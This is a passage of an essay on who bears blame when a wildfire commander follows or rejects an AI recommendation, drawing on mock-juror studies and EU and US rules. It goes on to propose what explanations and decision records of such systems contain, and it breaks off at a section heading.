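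The ministry's board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, looked beyond the people who fired. It found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its usual link to headquarters, which might have given the crew more information. It also found that training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

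The Patriot used fixed rules, which the board could compare with the Tornado's flight path to find the cause of the software's error. With a neural network like FireCon's, investigators would have no such rules to read. They would need the exact version of the model and the data it had that day to run it again.

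## Blame and liability when a person follows an AI recommendation

If investigators rerun a model and find that its advice was wrong, someone has to decide how much that excuses the commander who followed it. Few real negligence cases have involved AI advice, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which mock jurors judge invented medical cases.

### Following or rejecting, usual or unusual

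Blame for a decision can depend on whether the advice was unusual as well as on whether the person followed it. Suppose most experienced commanders would fall back from the ridge to the road, and that the outcome is bad in all four of these cases:

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends the road | Falls back, as most commanders would | Holds the ridge, against both the system and normal practice |
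| System recommends the ridge | Holds the ridge, against normal practice but with the system's support | Falls back, as most commanders would, against the system's advice |

Some legal scholars expected negligence law to favour normal practice. A doctor who gave an unusual treatment on a computer's advice would then be taking a legal risk, and might ignore good advice to avoid that risk.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,356 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the usual 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or rejected it. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether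 a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while American courts commonly leave the question to a jury. These are the average ratings:

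| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the usual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

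In the American results, following the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose it recommended. Giving the usual dose raised the rating by 0.68 and 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants therefore gave some weight to normal practice, as the scholars expected, but more to the AI's recommendation.

When the AI recommended the usual dose, following it was clearly safer for the doctor than rejecting it. The difference was 1.14 standard deviations in the first study, which is large, and roughly 0.4 in the second. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the difference was only 0.31 in the first study and was not significant in any of the second study's three groups.

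If the same pattern held for wildfires, the commander would face the least blame for retreating on the system's advice and the most for holding the ridge against that advice. If the system recommended holding the ridge, she would face similar blame whether she held it or retreated.

But participants knew how the treatment had turned out. When a doctor rejected the advice and harmed the patient, the advice appeared to have been right, so participants may have penalised the doctor for that mistake rather than for disagreeing with a computer. If a commander rejected advice to hold the ridge and failed to stop the fire at the road, nobody would know whether the ridge would have held, so the commander might get more sympathy than the doctor did.

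Many participants also struggled with the task. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, although the results were similar with everyone included. In the later study, the American sample fell from 2,291 to 1,202 after the researchers removed people who had not finished or had failed attention checks. Real juries would probably include people who would fail such checks.

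Even accurate figures for blame would not tell a commander to follow the system, because she also has to consider how likely each choice is to go wrong. Suppose that after a disaster she would face a 40% chance of blame if she had followed the advice and 60% if she had rejected it. If holding the ridge has a 30% chance of ending in disaster and falling back has a 10% chance, her overall risks are:

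$$\text{follow: } 0.30 \times 0.40 = 12\% \qquad \text{reject: } 0.10 \times 0.60 = 6\%$$

Rejecting the advice would be safer for the crews and would also halve the commander's risk of blame. With ten minutes to decide, she may not realize this, because she can imagine an investigator's questions more easily than she can estimate the chance of disaster. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability for Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that doctors who expect protection from liability are more likely to rely on AI tools, even when the recommendations are counterintuitive.

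### Rejecting a warning that was right

Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, led an experiment on the opposite mistake. More than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
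|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with an AI that was right hurt the radiologist a lot, while agreeing with one that was wrong helped only slightly. A commander could therefore reasonably worry more about having a rejected warning in the log than about having followed a bad recommendation. Some WFDSS users already had that worry.

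Bernstein's group then studied whether the radiologist's way of working affected people's judgments. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

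The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the extra reading reduced the blame without improving the result. That may be fair, because looking twice is more careful. But an agency could adopt a similar step, such as having commanders state their own choice before they see the recommendation, and find that it protected staff from blame without improving fire outcomes. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading first would also reduce blame when the AI misses the problem, which is closer to the case of a commander who follows bad advice.

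### Whether reading the reasons adds to the blame

A commander who reads the system's reasons has a chance to notice a wrong one, which could make her look more culpable if the fire line fails. Reading them could also make her look more careful than someone who followed a recommendation given without reasons. No experiment seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

The closest paper to this topic is *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023). In one of its studies, 209 Americans read about a company whose AI rejected a woman's job application. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or cited her being a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved.

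The ordinary explanation had no significant effect on blame for any of them. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI. A second study, of 406 people, used a case in which a hospital's AI judged a woman with heart attack symptoms to be a low priority. Again, an ordinary explanation did not shift blame by itself.

These results are weak evidence about commanders, because the "user" in both studies was an organisation that had handed the decision to a machine. Nobody in the scenarios read the explanation and then chose what to do. The first study was also designed to detect only medium-sized effects, so it could have missed smaller ones. Lima and colleagues mention an early experiment in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its own mistake.

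Researchers could test directly, and at little cost, whether explanations shift blame. They could describe the same failed stand on the ridge to all mock jurors and vary only what the commander's screen showed: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with a reason that had no visible fault, or a recommendation with a reason containing a wind figure she could have checked. Jurors might treat the last two very differently, and the question would then be too broad because it groups both kinds of explanation together.

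Legal writers do expect explanations to affect liability. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare an "Oracle", which gives doctors no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its advice. They argue that explainability is crucial to dividing liability between the doctor or hospital and the manufacturer. This makes sense because it is harder to fault a doctor for missing an error that nobody could see.

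*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), based on interviews with ten doctors, describes them as likely to combine an AI's explanation with what they learn from the AI itself, the interface and the rest of the clinic when they consider their legal position. A commander would also have radio reports and their own view of the fire, and an investigator could ask about all of these sources.

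### Whether anyone is fairly to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022), his argument assumes that holding someone responsible requires that they had control over what happened and could foresee it. A machine that keeps learning weakens both conditions, because its makers cannot fully predict what it will do and its operators cannot control it. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

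One reply is that even a complicated program is a tool whose behaviour results from decisions by the people who designed and used it. Another is that someone senior enough could accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have promised to do for crashes. This would settle who has to pay and who has to explain, but it seems odd to blame a person for something she could neither foresee nor prevent just because she volunteered.

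A few writers would hold the machine responsible, and the public is partly willing to do so. In two experiments with 200 people each, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) found that people blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same work on bail decisions (*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*). But an AI cannot suffer punishment, and if it took the blame, the families of injured firefighters would still not know who should have acted differently.

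Madeleine Elish's worry is almost the opposite of Matthias's. She argues that the blame falls on the nearest human, even if that person barely controlled the system. Lima and colleagues make a related argument in a 2022 paper, that an explanation can give people subject to an AI's decisions a false impression of control, which a developer could exploit to make scapegoats of them. A vendor could do the same to a commander by pointing to an explanation that she had no time to read or no means of checking.

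Some evidence counts against Elish's view, or at least against a strong version of it. Jurors in the chemotherapy experiments judged doctors less harshly if they had followed the AI. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision vignette* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 young adults read about a legal decision that went wrong. They rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI only organised documents, 4.44 when it made a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. Their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76 across these scenarios.

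People seem to blame the human less when the human had less control. However, the three stories differed in several ways at once, and the surviving records do not show exactly how the researchers assigned participants or why they left out 18 people. The participants also rated only the reviewer and the AI, so the experiment could not test Elish's concern that the people behind the system escape blame.

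A third group of writers puts more of the burden on those who chose, tested and deployed the system. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues from English law that a doctor should not have a duty to use or rely on an AI tool unless an institution has validated it and the doctor can get enough information to judge its output. A good accuracy record alone would not be enough. The doctor remains responsible at the bedside, but designers and hospitals have to justify more of what led up to the decision.

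The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show what an inquiry would miss if it examined only the pilots' actions. Software that relied on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew in the first crash had not heard of it. TracPlus recounts that a congressional inquiry blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the aviation regulator.

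The objection to sharing responsibility among many people is that each of them can become less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises this concern about doctors, who might check an AI's advice less if they feel the hospital and the developer will answer for it. Each group also has an interest in blaming the others. According to surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions.

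Giving each party a specific duty would partly answer that objection. A duty such as "the agency must test what happens when a weather feed fails" is much harder to pass on to someone else than "everyone is responsible for safety."

### Wind data three hours old

Suppose that at 2:40 p.m. the system recommends holding the ridge. It is relying on a weather station's 11:40 a.m. reading of 15 mph gusts, because the station's radio link failed after that. The screen shows "Gusts 15 mph" without the time of the reading. Gusts on the ridge have since reached 28 mph, but nobody has radioed this to the commander, who is on the sheltered side. She follows the recommendation. The fire crosses the line, burns two firefighters, and destroys nine houses.

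Falling back would have given up the houses anyway. The injuries are the harm that the choice to hold the ridge added, and this is what each party knew and could have done about it:

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The wind figure, but not its age; that wind often rises in the afternoon | Asked a lookout for a reading, or fallen back |
| Agency administrator | That crews were using the system, but probably nothing about its weather feed | Required a fresh wind reading before anyone held a line above a fire |
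| Agency | Whatever its tests had shown, which may be nothing if it never tested a failed feed | Tested that failure and refused to buy a system that hid it |
| Developer | That feeds fail, and that its software received a time with each reading | Displayed the time, or withheld the recommendation once the data were too old |

There is no responsibility gap here of the kind Matthias described, because the problem came from a timestamp the system's makers left out, not from learned behaviour they could not foresee. TracPlus warns that a system fed bad data produces output that looks the same as usual, so a developer or an agency in this field could hardly call the problem unforeseeable.

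His argument would be stronger if the data had been up to date and a neural network had given a wrong result for an unusual combination of wind and grass. Even then, someone would have decided to use the network in conditions where nobody had tested it.

Elish's warning fits the case better. The commander made the only decision that everybody could see, at a known time and under her name. The decisions about the screen and the contract were made months earlier in offices, and an inquiry might never examine them.

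The commander could still have checked the wind by calling the lookout, which would have taken about a minute. Whether she was careless not to call depends on what careful commanders normally do and on what the agency had told her. She had little reason to call if the agency trained her to regard the wind figure as live, but she has to explain why she didn't if it trained her to confirm the wind before every stand.

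On these facts, the developer and the agency are most to blame. They had months to deal with a failure they could have foreseen, while she had ten minutes and a reading that looked current. How much blame each of them bears depends on what the developer disclosed. If the manual stated that readings could be hours old, the agency should have acted on that warning. If the developer knew and didn't disclose it, as Boeing did with its software, the developer bears more of the blame. The administrator bears little blame unless someone had reported failed feeds on earlier fires and the administrator let crews keep using the system without a check.

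### If the screen had shown the time

Now suppose the screen reads "Gusts 15 mph, measured 11:40." The timestamp gives the commander reason to doubt the recommendation, and if she holds the ridge without checking the wind, she must explain that choice. The developer has fixed the most obvious design fault but still has to explain why the system recommended anything based on data that old.

How much blame shifts to the commander should depend on whether she could use the timestamp on the wind reading. If it appeared in small grey type among forty other figures, the developer could not fairly claim to have warned her. The same is true if most readings on that screen were hours old every afternoon, since she would have learned to ignore the warning. And if she had no lookout to call, she could learn from the timestamp only that she didn't know the current wind. Falling back might then have been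 the right response, but an agency that sends her out with no way to check a doubtful figure shares responsibility for what she does with it.

An agency could add a timestamp mainly to protect itself. The timestamp would still be useful, because it would prompt some commanders to call to check the reading. But investigators should ask what the agency expected a commander to do on seeing an old reading, and whether it had trained anyone to do that.

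The mock jurors' reactions are only weak evidence of how people would see this. Learning the AI's error rate made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, but that rate described the AI in general. A visible "11:40" is a specific warning, and jurors might hold it against a commander who ignored it.

The case also changes if no record survives of how old the data were. Under the English rules that Berz describes, courts can draw unfavourable conclusions about a party that failed to keep or disclose information within its control. Here the agency or the developer would have held that information. The commander could not have preserved a timestamp that never appeared on her screen, so its absence should not count against her.

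### How far medical findings apply to fires

The chemotherapy experiments depend on a published usual dose, and there is no equivalent standard for choosing between the ridge and the road. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the defendant did, and whether that view has a logical basis. Experienced fire officers could give a court respectable opinions for either choice, especially when national policy calls for both prompt suppression and firefighter safety. The distinction between advice that follows normal practice and advice that departs from it may therefore be too unclear to protect anyone.

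A jury would also rarely decide such a case, because legal barriers keep many federal suppression decisions out of court and a judge without a jury hears the negligence claims that go ahead. Investigators from the fire service are more likely to judge the commander, so the German doctors may be a better comparison than the American public. They rated the doctor's decisions 0.67 points higher on average than the Americans did, so fellow firefighters might be more lenient too. But those doctors had no stake in the case, whereas an agency investigating its own fire may prefer to blame the commander rather than the system it bought.

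The harm also differs. A doctor chooses a dose for one patient, who can usually consent to the risk. The commander weighs nine families' houses against the safety of crews who must go where she sends them, and people may judge her harshly for reasons unrelated to the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues tested only one cancer case, and they caution that judgments could also change with the stakes and the time pressure.

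Normal practice can also change. Tobia and colleagues expect any legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use becomes more common. If most commanders came to follow a system's recommendations, a commander who fell back because she distrusted the wind figure would be going against both the system and normal practice, the position that the mock jurors judged most harshly.

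## What the explanation and the record must contain

When crews relied on a three-hour-old wind reading, much of the blame depended on whether the screen showed the reading's age. Neither the European Union's AI law nor American fire policy specifically requires a screen to show it, but both contain closely related rules that an agency can extend to cover it.

### Whether European law covers a suppression recommender

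The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that dispatch emergency services, such as firefighters, or "establish priority in the dispatching of" them (European Union, 2024).

A program that assigns crews to fires, like the one by Boussioux and colleagues, fits that wording closely. So does the software that Harrison Leahy, a squad leader on a federal hotshot crew, told Tricomi and Hope he wanted (*OGC Climate and Disaster Resilience Pilot IV*, 2025). It would estimate how long units will take to arrive and recommend a response based on the fire's likely size by then.

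The Forest Service's map of control locations rates places but doesn't dispatch crews, so it probably falls outside the entry. Advice to hold a ridge is harder to classify. The crews are already at the fire, so moving them between lines looks more like command than dispatch. But a lawyer for the nine households could reply that the advice sets priorities because it determines which emergency the crews attend.

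A vendor cannot avoid the entry just by leaving the final decision to a commander. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. The Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment. The map's developer might claim that exemption, but the Commission would assess connected programs as one system, so the map could lose it if its scores fed a program that dispatched crews.

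These guidelines are still a draft. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*).

If a recommender is high-risk, four duties matter most here:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The system automatically records events, and its provider and user keep the logs for at least six months | The commander's reason, and what the screen showed |
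| Information for users | Instructions give the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Anything short enough to read during a fire |
| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice faults, and reject or stop its output | How much time they need to do this |
| Explanation to affected people | Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were | Any explanation for the commander before she decides |

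The last duty could help the owners of the nine houses, but they would have to show that they were subject to a decision based on the system's output. That would be easier to show if a program sent their crew elsewhere than if a commander moved her own line.

The six-month minimum is a short time to keep logs of a fatal fire. Prosecutors charged the commander of the Thirtymile Fire more than five years after the fire. Under that minimum, a fire service could lawfully have deleted the logs long before the charges, unless another law required it to keep them.

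The duties start on 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Some fire services may have until 2 August 2030, which *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a post on the legal blog datalawgy, gives as the final deadline for systems that public authorities use. The later date matters mainly for systems already on the market when the duties begin.

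### What American rules ask agencies to write down

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For those systems it called for testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. Advice to keep two crews above a fire seems to qualify, though an agency could argue that the commander's own judgment is the principal basis for her decision. The memorandum covers how agencies adopt and supervise a system but does not require them to store what a commander saw before a particular decision.

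TracPlus argues that the United States has moved in the opposite direction from Europe, citing a January 2025 executive order that left agencies to verify AI for themselves. This fairly describes outside regulation but omits the rules the government set for its own agencies three months later.

Fire policy covers records in more detail. The 2026 standards from the National Interagency Fire Center repeat a 2009 instruction that managers document their decisions and the reasons for them. The incident commander must make sure the fire's documentation is complete. Incoming crews must get a documented briefing even on a type 4 fire. The Interior Department treats all its wildfire records as permanent, which is far stricter than Europe's six-month requirement.

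WFDSS (2026) provides a decision form for use when its website is down. The form has spaces for the rationale, the weather, firefighter safety, a comparison of strategies, and "decision update triggers", which are the conditions that should make managers reconsider. It also has a blank space for a summary of any analysis. A manager could describe an AI recommendation there, but the form has no separate field for which version of the model produced it or how old its data were.

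On the same form, managers score a fire on items such as its likely duration and the exposure of firefighters, and the total score determines the recommended level of management team. Anyone who chooses a different level must write down why, but nobody has to give a reason for following the recommendation. A similar rule for suppression advice would make agreeing with the system less work than disagreeing with it.

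### What the commander needs to see

The commander needs to know what the system recommends and when the advice expires. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *NWCG Incident Response Pocket Guide (IRPG)* (2025), which firefighters carry, warns that people accept more risk as they get close to finishing a task. A crew that has nearly completed a line may want ten more minutes whatever the fire is doing. An expiry time forces a new decision before the crew reaches that point.

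The advice's expiry time can be based on how long the crews need to get out. On the ridge, the fire should arrive at 4:10, but could arrive by 3:25 if gusts reach 25 mph, the strongest in which anyone has tested the system. Suppose the crews need 15 minutes to reach the road and the agency wants another 10 in reserve. The advice should then expire at 3:00, the latest the commander could learn of stronger wind and still get everyone out as planned. According to the pocket guide, a fire can go from blowing up to overrunning a crew in as little as five minutes, so she still needs a lookout until 3:00.

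The commander also needs to see the best alternative and the margin between it and the recommendation. Miller's survey found that people usually want to know why one action is better than another, and here the alternative is the road, which she was already considering. Without the margin, she cannot tell a clear recommendation from a near tie. If nobody has measured how reliably the system separates the two plans, the screen should label the choice as close instead of showing a precise difference.

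The explanation should state a condition that would reverse the advice, so that the commander can use what she learns after the recommendation appears. Firefighters already use such conditions, which they call trigger points, and under the pocket guide, lookouts should know them.

### Setting a trigger with time to spare

So far the trigger for leaving the ridge has been gusts above 25 mph, but a closer look at the numbers shows that 25 is too high. At 20 mph the crews finish 40 minutes before the fire arrives. At 25 mph the fire arrives 5 minutes before they finish. If the effect is even between those two speeds, each extra mile per hour costs 9 minutes. Let $g$ be the gust speed and $d$ the number of minutes by which the crews are running late. The time in hand is:

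$$\text{time in hand} = 40 - 9(g - 20) - d$$

The trigger depends on how much time in hand the agency insists on:

| Time in hand required | Trigger if crews are on time | Trigger if crews are 10 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 mph | 23.3 mph |
| 20 minutes | 22.2 mph | 21.1 mph |

An agency that wants 20 minutes should therefore display 22 mph. The model can supply the 9 minutes, but how much time crews must have is a decision about acceptable risk, which the agency should make before the season instead of leaving it to the software.

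The second column shows why a single trigger can mislead. Neither gusts of 21.5 mph nor a ten-minute delay would reverse the advice alone, but together they would. A display with room for only one trigger should at least recalculate it when the crew boss reports a delay.

### Old data, small samples and missing factors

The commander needs to know the age of the data because a wrong input can look like a right one. TracPlus reports that the GPS data feeding fire systems can get worse over a season without operators noticing. Some delays are normal. Howard told Congress that a low-orbiting satellite can take more than an hour to return to the same fire, so a fire edge that looks current at 2:40 may date from before 1:40. A wind-driven fire could have crossed a road since then.

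The program should label any value that stands in for missing data. If a weather station on a ridge stops reporting, for example, the program may substitute a forecast wind speed so that it can keep running. The screen should then read "forecast, no reading since 11:40", because a plain "20 mph" would hide the substitution.

An accuracy figure helps only if it comes from similar conditions, and the screen should show it as a count. Suppose lines held on 41 of 50 past fires (82%) where the system advised holding, but only nine of those fires had gusts above 20 mph, and lines held on six of the nine (67%). With so few windy fires, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 88%. A commander who sees "six of nine" instead of "67%" can tell that the estimate rests on few fires. Mastrianni and colleagues found mixed results on whether people want such figures.

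The commander also has to know what the model leaves out. The U.S. Forest Service warns that FireCon does not account for safety, and for the crews on the ridge that warning could matter more than the score. The wind there exceeds 10 mph and the slope exceeds 20%. Beyond either limit, according to the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, crews have less time to use an escape route and may need a safety zone more than twice as large.

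Some firefighters would like AI to fill this gap. People who spoke to Tricomi and Hope were interested in maps that colour good escape areas green and no-go areas red. Connor Miller, a federal helicopter crew member, told them that anything AI does for safety "needs to be checked and verified." His caution is a good argument for adding details that a crew can check, such as "Road open, 12 minutes on foot, last confirmed yesterday", because they can't check a colour on its own.

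### What investigators need afterwards

A decision record stores what the system recommended, the inputs it used, what the person decided, and why. Investigators need the exact model version because developers update models, and the version running in October may not give the same advice as the one running in July. They also need the inputs, with the time of each one, to tell whether an error came from the model or from the weather feed.

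The agency should save the model's output as well as its version and inputs, because rerunning the model later might not reproduce that output. The program by Boussioux and colleagues can run out of time, so the same version with the same inputs might find a different plan on a faster computer. Language models can also give different answers to the same question.

The record should also save what the screen showed. In the stale wind case, a log of the system's data would include the time of the reading and make the commander look better informed than she was. A saved image of the screen and a note of which panels she opened, and when, would correct that. The note should count only as evidence of what she could have read, since she may have been on the radio and not read an open panel.

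The commander's decision and her reason for it must be recorded before anyone knows the result. After a fire crosses a containment line, even an honest commander may remember having had more doubts than she did.

The record should say more about the outcome than whether the line "held" or "failed". If rain put the fire out half a mile from the line, the fire never tested it, and counting the line as a success would inflate the system's measured accuracy. The record should also note whether the crews carried out the plan. If the system advised sending two crews and only one went, the line's failure is poor evidence about the advice.

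The agency should keep all of this in its own files. TracPlus warns against leaving records in a vendor's system, where the vendor controls their format and who can see them. TracPlus has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound, because after a failure a vendor has a stake in what the records show.

### How this compares with a fire briefing

Firefighters already have a standard way of telling one another what to do and why. The checklist in the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Operational Briefings* starts with the situation, including past, current and expected weather, then covers the mission. According to the group, the format came from military orders, and reviewers had questioned the quality of fire briefings after the deaths on the South Canyon Fire in 1994. The pocket guide also requires leaders to explain the task, its purpose and how things should look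 when it is done.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who studied fatal wildfires, proposed a briefing in five parts. It matches the list above quite well:

| Weick's briefing | Counterpart in an AI explanation |
|---|---|
| What I think we face | Expected arrival of the fire, with the age of the data |
| What I think we should do | The action and its expiry time |
| Why | The best alternative and the margin |
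| What to watch, because a change would put us in a new situation | The condition that reverses the advice |
| Tell me what you don't understand, can't do or see differently | None |

The empty cell is a weakness. A crew boss who hears a bad order can object, and the person giving the order may change it. If the commander knows that gusts are at 28 mph, she should be able to enter that figure and get new advice. If the system cannot recalculate in time, it should withdraw the old recommendation, because its main input is wrong.

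Weick's five parts don't cover how accurate the source is or what it leaves out, probably because people who brief each other often know each other. A commander may remember that a division supervisor is good on timber fires but bad with wind, while she has no such history with a program introduced in June.

The procedure for refusing a risky assignment suggests also including any earlier refusal and the reason for it. According to California Professional Firefighters' *When to Say No*, firefighters have a right and an obligation to report safety problems, and supervisors must take their concerns seriously. Someone who considers an assignment unsafe must also, as far as possible, suggest a safer way to do it. If the supervisor then offers the job to another crew, he must tell them that somebody turned it down, and why.

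Software could easily lose a commander's reason for rejecting a recommendation. Suppose a commander refuses to keep a crew on a ridge because the escape road is blocked. When a new commander takes over and the program runs again with the same inputs, it makes the same recommendation, with no sign that anyone has rejected it. The screen should show the earlier refusal and its reason until somebody resolves the problem. The software should also let commanders refuse without proposing an alternative, since a blocked escape road is reason enough to get people off a ridge.

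### One recommendation at three lengths

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a ten-second message has room for about 25 words. For the ridge at 2:40 it could be:

> **Hold the ridge. Fall back to the road if gusts pass 22 mph. Gusts forecast at 20, not measured. Advice ends at 3:00.**

The lookout has just reported gusts of 28 mph, and the system has no tested estimate for gusts that strong, so the commander can reject the advice without reading further. She should start moving the crews immediately, because the fire could arrive well before 3:25.

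The ten-second message does not mention that the model does not account for escape routes. This limitation is the same every day, so the agency can teach it in training, repeat it at the morning briefing and print it permanently beside the score. The message should cover what has changed since the morning. An agency whose crews come from many places and may have missed the training could reasonably include the limitation and drop the expiry time to make room.

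With two minutes, the commander or an analyst could look at this:

| | Hold the ridge | Fall back to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Line ready | 3:30 | Now |
| Fire expected | 4:10 | 5:20 |
| Houses behind the line | 9 | 0 |
| Past results in similar wind | Held on 6 of 9 fires | Held on 8 of 9 fires |

> **Main reason:** The ridge protects nine houses, and crews should finish with 40 minutes to spare. The agency requires 20.
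> **Reverses if:** Gusts pass 22 mph, or crews run more than 20 minutes late. Smaller changes in both together can also reverse it.
> **Data:** Gust speeds come from the 6:00 a.m. forecast, with no reading on the ridge. The fire edge comes from a 1:25 p.m. satellite pass. At 2:30 p.m., the crew boss reported when crews expected to finish.
> **Tested range:** Gusts up to 25 mph.
> **Not considered:** Escape routes, crew fatigue and closed roads.
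> **Earlier refusals:** None.

This view gives the reason for the system's recommendation and most of the ways it could be wrong. It is faithful only if tests show that houses and the time available drive the recommendation.

The full record adds what happened next:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Hold the ridge, issued 2:40, expires 3:00 |
| Model | Version number, settings, computing time allowed |
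| Inputs | Every value the model used, with its source and time |
| Screen | Saved image; short message displayed at 2:40; longer view not opened |
| New information | Lookout reported gusts of 28 mph at 2:40 |
| Decision | Fall back to the road, 2:42 |
| Reason | Recording of the commander: "Gusts are over the limit, pull back to the road" |
| Outcome | Crews at the road by 2:58; fire crossed the ridge at 3:12; nine houses burned; no injuries |
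| Unknown | Whether the crews could have held the ridge |

Without the last row, someone reading the record a year later could see that the commander rejected the advice and lost nine houses, and unfairly conclude that following the advice would have saved them.

### Which items a rule requires

The European duties below apply only if the system is high-risk, and only once they take effect. Some entries are supported by evidence, but it comes from other kinds of work rather than from experiments on wildfire commanders.

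| Item | Law or agency rule | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Action and expiry | None | Inference from how quickly fires change |
| Alternative and margin | WFDSS has a space for comparing strategies | Research on everyday explanations supports the comparison; the margin is inference |
| Condition that reverses the advice | WFDSS has a space for triggers on strategic decisions | Established fire practice; applying it to AI is inference |
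| Age of data and gaps | In Europe, overseers must be able to notice faults | Known delays in fire data; putting the age on the screen is inference |
| Accuracy in similar conditions | In Europe, the instructions must give accuracy | Mixed evidence from medicine; putting it on the screen is inference |
| What the model ignores | In Europe, the instructions must give known limits | FireCon's omission of safety; putting it on the screen is inference |
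| Earlier refusals | A rule covers refusals between crews | Extending it to AI advice is inference |
| Model version, inputs and output | In Europe, automatic logs, with few details specified | Inference from past investigations |
| What the screen showed | None | Inference |
| Decision and reason | In the United States, for published decisions | Past fires where nobody recorded the reasons |
| Outcome | In the United States, a history file of significant events | Linking it to each recommendation is inference |

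Neither the European nor the American rules in the column clearly cover a decision that a commander has to make on a ridge in ten minutes. Most of what the European rules require could go in a manual that the commander last opened months earlier, and most of the American rules concern strategy that a group settles over hours.

### Whether records would burden crews

Commanders have good reason to dread more paperwork. When a decision needs several approvals, users email the approvals and signature blocks and paste them into the rationale, a process that "can easily be delayed," according to the WFDSS instructions. A commander on a type 4 fire has no staff to do this.

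The record above requires little work from her. Software can save the version, inputs, output and screen. The lookout's report and her own order could come from recorded radio traffic or a device in her truck. Her only extra task is to say why she made the decision, which takes about ten seconds, or two minutes over a shift with 12 such decisions. A five-minute form for each decision would take an hour, and she would probably fill it in from memory at midnight.

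A commander should never have to wait for the record before giving an order. If the connection fails, the device should store the entry and send it later, much as WFDSS lets managers use a paper form and transcribe it afterwards. If she has no time to give a reason, for example because she is getting people off a ridge, the reason should stay blank until someone asks her for it, and the blank should not be taken as a sign of carelessness. The entry should show when she answered.

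Crews are also more likely to tolerate a record that helps them. The pocket guide tells them to hold a review as soon as possible after the event, covering what they planned, what happened, why, and what to do next time. They can use the record to answer much of the first two questions while they still remember enough to argue about why things happened.

### Whether records would make commanders defensive

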